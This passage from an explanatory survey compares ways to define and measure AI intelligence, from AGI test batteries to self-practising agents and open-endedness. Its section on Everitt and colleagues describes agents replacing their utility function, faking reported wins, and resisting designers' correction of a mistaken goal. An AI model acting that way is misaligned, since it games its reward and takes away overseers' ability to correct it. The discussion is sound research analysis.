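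For almost any behaviour, one can invent a reward afterwards that makes it optimal, for example by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what it did. Saying that some reward must exist, even if nobody can write it down, therefore doesn't help. The agent that does nothing can have a nearly perfect universal score for much the same reason. According to Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton holds that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way, which doesn't require the agent to contain a goal. This may be a good way to explain what a research agent did, but a test needs a measure that could have shown that the agent chose badly.

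Some reinforcement-learning researchers have doubts about the framework itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as one of three "dogmas" of the field. Another is treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation.

### A battery of ten human abilities

Since nobody can compute the universal score, a practical test has to use a smaller set of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score. The abilities are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on mental tests.

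| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is more useful than the total. GPT-5 got 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but none for storing new long-term memories. An employer who wants reports written might consider it nearly complete, while one who wants a colleague to learn the job over several months would not. Equal weights are a choice, as is a reference machine. The weights don't affect a score of 100%, which requires all ten abilities, but below that, different weights could change which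 of two models ranks higher.

This is close to Boring's battery of 1923, but Boring was interested in what the separate tests had in common, while Hendrycks and colleagues add them up. They say their score leaves out physical skills and doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

The tester sets the problem for almost every ability, so a system could score 100% without having to decide which problem was worth solving. For example, planning means devising steps towards "a specific goal", and one test of producing ideas asks for several solutions to a given practical problem.

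Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to any fixed set of tasks that is supposed to represent intelligence. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot for handball and badminton because those are the tasks in the test. It then fails at polo. They also found that models' results on ARC puzzles differed considerably from their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They propose measuring generality instead, as a model's average performance over a whole range of tasks:

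generality = Σ Q(t) × f(t),

where f(t) is performance on task t and Q(t) is how often that task comes up. They add that testers should examine how success falls with difficulty, since two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their set is less fixed than it looks, because it specifies abilities rather than a list of questions, and testers can use the best questions available at the time. Dhar and colleagues' measure also needs somebody to choose Q, which has the same role as 2^(−K) in the universal score. An existing business could estimate Q by counting how often each kind of job arises, but a new laboratory has no record of the questions it ought to ask.

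### Superhuman adaptable intelligence and no free lunch

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague (2026) argue that AI research should stop aiming for generality. They argue that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for instance, is bad at chess by any non-human standard because ordinary programs easily beat him, even though he is widely considered the greatest chess player ever.

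They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, but they reject the word "general" and the comparison with human scores.

Part of their case is the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, which shows that no method works best on every problem. Suppose a program has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to guess the next one. Of the possible sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1. If they all count equally, every method is right half the time. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and it makes the right assumption about which.

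Goldfeder and colleagues therefore call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. But the universal score gives more weight to simpler environments, so a program that guesses 0 in the example, which is the simpler pattern, can do better than average. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't master infinitely many tasks, since the energy for each would approach zero. The definition doesn't require an agent to master every task, because it measures degrees of intelligence. The theorem does show that an agent's score depends on the weights, which is the same weakness that Leike and Hutter found.

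The energy argument also depends on tasks competing for resources. Sometimes they do. For example, a system for predicting protein structures probably won't improve by learning to fold laundry. But what a system learns for one task can also help with others, as reading helps with both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that they confuse general with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis argues that the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, since Hassabis is describing an ideal case.

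Learning speed is easier to measure than a universal score, but testers still have to decide which skills to include. Suppose one agent learns a warehouse job in a day and a laboratory job in nine, while another needs four days for each. The second is faster on average, but a warehouse company would prefer the first. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside human abilities only if they have "utility". They leave the meaning of utility to other work, though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. This leaves out most of the problem for a system that chooses its own tasks, because the system has to decide what is useful.

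### Intelligence as particular to a task

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, doubt that an agent has any general intelligence to measure. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and attribute it to the agent together with its surroundings. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but none can alone. Similarly, a man with Alzheimer's disease might find his way to a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a grid, and get there faster with a notebook of directions. Lost in the woods without his phone, he might not find his way back to his car.

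Several earlier cases fit this view. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, Claudius's shop improved with better tools as well as newer models, and one Waymo passed a school bus because of a remote worker's answer. A score for the model or the car alone would not have reflected everything that determined the result.

Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is always particular to a task and a context. They treat doing well on any universal score or test battery as a single specific task, rather than rejecting such measures altogether. This is also an answer to the higher-objective argument. Choosing research questions may be a task under some larger measure, but doing well on that measure is one more particular task, and somebody chose the measure's weights.

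One objection is that if every change of context counts, nobody can compare anything. A man with a notebook in the morning would be a different system from the same man in the evening. They reply that only some changes matter, just as a statistician fitting a line holds its slope fixed while the data points vary. However, they don't say which changes matter, so a tester has to decide, as engineers do when they list a car's operating conditions.

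Their view may also understate how much carries over from one context to another. An employer who moves a good engineer to a new factory expects her to do better than a random person, and is usually right. A measure of average performance like the one Dhar and colleagues propose can capture this without assuming she has a single quantity of intelligence. Barack and Jaegle allow such averages if the tester states the tasks and weights, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call the result intelligence.

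They also accept that an agent can change its own context, which can change the tasks it faces. A score for the agent in its old context may then no longer apply.

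## Systems that generate and revise their own tasks

Some AI systems invent tasks to practise on. A robot that practises with small boxes so that it can later stack large ones has chosen a task without changing its goal. Its goal would change if it gave up stacking for something else. Researchers have built several systems that choose tasks, but what they know about agents that change their goals comes mostly from theory.

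### The practice loop

A system that sets its own tasks typically repeats five steps:

1. Propose a task, often by altering one it has already attempted.
2. Estimate whether it can learn anything from the task.
3. Attempt the task.
4. Judge whether the attempt succeeded.
5. Update its skills and its record of which tasks deserve more practice.

Tasks that are far too easy or far too hard teach the system nothing. One simple rule for the second step is therefore to pick tasks that it completes about half the time. Another is to measure progress. Suppose a robot makes 200 attempts at each of four tasks:

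| Task | Success in first 100 attempts | Success in next 100 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two boxes | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Stack five boxes | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Stack 20 boxes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Predict a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Stacking five boxes is the only task worth more practice. The 50% rule would also select the coin toss, and would keep selecting it indefinitely, though there is nothing to learn from it. But measuring progress takes many attempts. The standard error of the 15-point gain is about 7 points, so even this gain is barely distinguishable from luck. A system with thousands of possible tasks can't make 200 attempts at each, so it has to guess its progress on a task from similar ones.

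### POET, Voyager and AdA

POET, which researchers at Uber published in 2019, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it generated. Each walker had its own course. POET made small random changes to the courses and kept the new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers. It also periodically moved walkers to other courses, in case a skill learned on one helped on another.

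Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that, after billions of simulated steps, POET's walkers could cross courses that direct training couldn't solve. Other courses that POET generated had served as unplanned stepping stones. But people had decided which features a course could have, and Hughes and colleagues expect POET to stop producing anything new once its walkers can handle every possible terrain. People had also fixed the reward for walking, so the walkers' goal stayed the same as the courses changed.

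Voyager, a 2023 system that plays the building game Minecraft, generated tasks with a language model instead of random changes. The model also wrote a program for each task and checked whether it had worked. Successful programs went into a library for use in harder tasks. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, so it is less likely to propose collecting 61 pieces of gravel and then 62. Which tasks count as interesting therefore depends on the model the developers chose. They also chose the final measures, which included how many different items Voyager obtained and how quickly it progressed through the game's sequence of tools.

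Google DeepMind's AdA drew its practice tasks from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, prioritizing those that offered the most to learn. It learned to handle more and more of the test environments that DeepMind had kept out of training. After about a month of training, however, new abilities began to appear less often. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of AdA's neural network.

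### SIMA 2 in generated worlds

SIMA 2, a more recent DeepMind agent, follows instructions and holds conversations in 3D games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent can also act in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model, and that it improves in new worlds using only experience it generates itself. Google's Gemini model proposes a task and estimates how well SIMA 2 performed. DeepMind then uses the attempts to train the next version.

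A world generator offers far more variety than POET's list of obstacles. The remaining limits are harder to see, because they depend on which worlds Genie can generate, which tasks Gemini proposes, and what Gemini accepts as success. SIMA 2 is also built on Gemini, so the agent and its judge may share some weaknesses, as the shop agent Claudius and its supervisor did.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead an agent, because its success labels are least reliable on the hard tasks where the agent has most to learn. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, and the agent makes 1,000 attempts at a task it completes 10% of the time. The judge accepts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so half of the attempts it labels as successes are failures. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, only about 1% of the accepted attempts would be failures.

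DeepMind ran its own evaluation of SIMA 2. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent still struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and "goal verification". This weakness also limits the practice loop, since a system can't learn much from a task without a way to check whether it succeeded.

### A definition of open-endedness

POET and AdA both slowed down or were bound to. Hughes and colleagues define what a system would need to never slow down. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. A product can be anything the system makes, such as an obstacle course, a theorem or a new version of an agent.

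Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after studying the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will always meet a product later that is harder to predict, though not every product has to be harder than the one before. Learnability means that studying more of the history always makes a given later product easier to predict.

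Random noise does not meet the definition. An observer who knows that a die is fair has a five-in-six chance of guessing the next roll wrong, whichever roll it is and however many earlier rolls they have seen, so neither condition holds. If the die is loaded, the observer's guesses improve for a while, but the thousandth roll is still no harder to predict than the hundredth.

A repeated pattern, such as red, green, blue, red, green, blue, also fails. Once the observer spots the pattern, the error is zero for every later item, so the items never get harder and more study can't reduce the error.

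A growing body of mathematics may well pass. Suppose one could score how badly an observer predicts the theorems of a given year, from 0 for perfectly to 1 for not at all. The numbers here are invented:

| Mathematics the observer has studied | Error for 1950 | Error for 1980 | Error for 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1900 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Up to 1940 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The errors rise from left to right, as novelty requires, because later theorems use ideas the observer has never seen. They also fall from top to bottom, as learnability requires, because later mathematics builds on earlier mathematics.

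Novelty alone isn't enough. Hughes and colleagues imagine a television that shows random noise and occasionally switches to an unrelated kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the viewer, but the earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next one.

No finite record can show that a condition holds forever, so a tester has to choose a time limit. Hughes and colleagues call AdA open-ended with a horizon of about one month. The definition also doesn't account for how fast novelty grows. If the errors for successive products were 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, halving the distance to 1 each time, the novelty condition would hold forever, even though each product would soon be barely more surprising than the last. To compare two systems, a tester would have to add a measure of how fast novelty grows.

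### How the verdict depends on the observer

In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system that designs aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who could be surprised by the designs and learn from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them, or for a superintelligent alien, which would understand every design and find nothing new.

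The observer's memory also matters. Someone who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles keeps learning new ideas until she begins to forget the earlier ones. Learnability then fails, because reading more no longer helps her. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed dataset may likewise seem open-ended to people because their memory is limited. An observer who could model all of the training data would eventually find nothing new in the output.

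The error function ℓ also expresses what the observer finds interesting. One observer may try to predict an aircraft's range and another its colour, and they can disagree about whether the same designs are open-ended. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ beforehand, without knowing the system, because otherwise a suitable choice could make almost anything look open-ended. One could treat open-endedness as the higher objective of all a system's tasks, but ℓ would then be part of the performance measure, and somebody would still have to choose it.

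Neither condition requires a system's products to be valuable or safe, so a series of increasingly ingenious computer viruses could satisfy both. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics or all proteins might spend its time on obscure theorems or useless proteins. They add that nobody knows how to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended, and that people can't oversee products they no longer understand. Such products would fail the learnability condition for human observers, but a virus that is easy to understand can still do a lot of damage.

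### Agents that can change their goals

POET, Voyager and SIMA 2 choose new tasks but cannot change what counts as success overall. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines agents that can. In its model, each action affects the world and can replace the agent's utility function, a formula that scores what happens from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the total of its future scores, with later scores counting for less.

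Their example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug through which it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program wins half its games now and would win only 10% after the change, because it would no longer have any reason to play well. If each game counts 90% as much as the one before, an average score of r per game has a total value of

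r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the program could calculate the value of the change:

| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 5 | 10 | Change |
| By its present goal, assuming it will still play as well ("ignorant") | 5 | 5 | Either |
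| By its present goal, expecting to play worse ("realistic") | 5 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent adopts the easy goal because every game will count as perfect under it. The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid the change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because its future self would lose more games. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent with an optimal starting policy makes only changes that leave its behaviour equally good by its original goal.

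The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do to it. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, which the agent can do without changing its goal. And keeping the original goal is only desirable if the designers specified it correctly. If they made a mistake, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

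### When the old and new goals disagree

For the same reason, an agent's performance becomes hard to measure once its goal changes. Suppose a research agent first aims to propose as many new drug compounds as possible, then changes its goal to proposing compounds that pass a toxicity test.

| Result per month | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds proposed (old goal) | 100 | 40 |
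| Compounds that pass the test (new goal) | 5 | 12 |

The agent's performance has fallen by 60% when measured by the old goal and risen by 140% when measured by the new one. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original goal, so by their standard the agent has become worse. A realistic agent would have refused to make the change, even if its owner had wanted safe compounds all along.

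The new goal seems better to most people because they know what drugs are for, which the table doesn't show. An agent that had switched to writing as many pages of notes as possible would also score lower on the old goal and higher on the new one, so a tester can't tell from the scores alone whether an agent revised its goal sensibly or just chose an easier one. If both scores had risen, the tester wouldn't need to choose between the goals, but an agent that changes its goal will usually put less effort into the old one.

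An outside criterion, such as how many compounds eventually become approved medicines, could settle the matter. Someone other than the agent would have to choose it, ideally before seeing the results. Waymo's requirements changed in a similar way when regulators and school officials objected to what the cars did around buses, but the cars had no part in setting the new ones.

### Wang's definition

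Some researchers define intelligence as adaptation rather than success at a task. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, describes it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang uses the last phrase to mean that the system has limited processing power and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and have time limits, and that tasks can be about anything.

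By this definition, a program that sorts a list perfectly has no intelligence because it always does the same thing. Wang accepts that such a program is often the better choice. If conditions are stable and an engineer already has an efficient method, a system that adapts will probably be slower and less reliable. An engineer who calls a warehouse robot intelligent because it works well is therefore using the word in a different sense from Wang.

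Wang designed a reasoning system called NARS along these lines. Its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience, and it can revise them at any time. Its inference rules and the routines that control its reasoning are mostly built in, so people still determine much of how the system reasons, but not which tasks it does.

The definition is hard to turn into a test because Wang counts the attempt to adapt, not the result. Suppose a shop agent has sold a lot of ice cream on each of the last 30 warm days, so it orders more for the next week. If it then snows, the agent loses money, even though it adapted sensibly to its experience. Another agent that ignored its sales records and happened to order less would make more profit while adapting less.

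A tester would therefore have to judge whether each adjustment was reasonable given the agent's experience, and would need a standard for what counts as reasonable. Averaging results over many shops and seasons would remove some of the luck, but the tester would have to choose which ones to include. Wang thinks one system can be more intelligent than another, for instance by adapting more efficiently, but that a fixed set of problems may not be able to measure this. Like Chollet, he points out that developers could train a system for those problems alone.

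Wang objects to Legg and Hutter's universal score because its ideal agent, AIXI, can examine every possibility with unlimited computing power. He argues that people don't usually consider exhaustive search an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that intelligence tests have time limits. Anyone testing his definition therefore has to decide how much time and computing power to allow.

### Artificial adaptive intelligence

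Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, offers something easier to count. The book, a self-published monograph without experiments, proposes a stage between today's AI and general intelligence. A system reaches this stage to the extent that it performs well on a wide range of tasks without people having to adjust its hyperparameters. These are settings that developers choose, such as how large a step a model takes each time it learns from an error. The proposed adaptivity index is

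α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ,

where h is the average number of settings people have to choose for each task, h_max is the number for a system that specialists have tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialists' result. If the specialists choose 50 settings and the new system needs five and performs 95% as well, its index is (1 − 5/50) × 0.95, or about 0.86. A system that needs 20 settings gets only 0.6, even if it fully matches the specialists' performance.

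Developers could raise this number by giving 15 of the 20 settings default values and no longer mentioning them. The second system's index would rise to 0.9 although it had learned nothing new. Kriuk anticipates this and counts defaults as human decisions, but testers would need a complete list of defaults, including those in software that other people wrote.

The book also gives a second version of the index, which leaves out performance and is the weighted average of how far the system chooses each setting itself. A system that chose all of its settings and reached 30% of the specialists' performance would score 0.3 on the first version and 1, the maximum, on the second. People also have to choose the weights, since some settings matter more than others.

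Kriuk suggests further measures that a tester could apply more directly. One is to change the operating conditions without telling the system, then record how often it notices, how quickly it responds and how often it reports a change that didn't happen. If a tester makes 20 changes and the system detects 16 but also raises four false alarms, its detection rate is 80% and a fifth of its alarms are false. This test would have been useful for Waymo's cars before the floods.

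Kriuk's proposal doesn't cover goal revision. Kriuk states that an adaptive system still gets its goals from an operator, and attributes the ability to form and revise goals only to general intelligence. The performance share ρ also requires tasks on which specialists have already set a standard. A system with a perfect index could therefore configure itself for any task in the set without deciding which task was worth doing. Kriuk also acknowledges that adaptivity has no standard benchmark.

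### Measuring change over time

A tester can also measure the same system repeatedly to see whether it learns to solve harder problems. *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (Truong and Truong, 2026) proposes doing this with a simulated workshop, in which a system must turn raw materials into a required object within a limited number of actions. A program generates the problems and can make them harder by requiring longer plans, adding constraints or types of parts, or hiding some of the effects of combining parts.

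The system's ceiling is the highest difficulty at which it still solves at least 70% of the problems. The drift rate is

(ceiling at the end − ceiling at the start) / time between the tests.

If the ceiling rises from six-step plans to 12-step plans over three months, the drift rate is two steps a month. Truong and Truong also compare each solution with earlier ones to check whether the system is finding new methods or only refining an old one. They focus on qualitative patterns and report that in later phases the ceiling rose in jumps while the solutions stayed varied.

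The ceiling is well defined only if problems can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. One system might manage 12-step plans with two constraints while another manages six-step plans with five, and someone has to decide which is harder. People also choose the 70% threshold and the program that generates the problems, and they keep the mix of problems the same across tests so that the results are comparable. If a system changed its goal and stopped making the required objects, its measured ceiling would drop sharply, whether or not the new goal was better.
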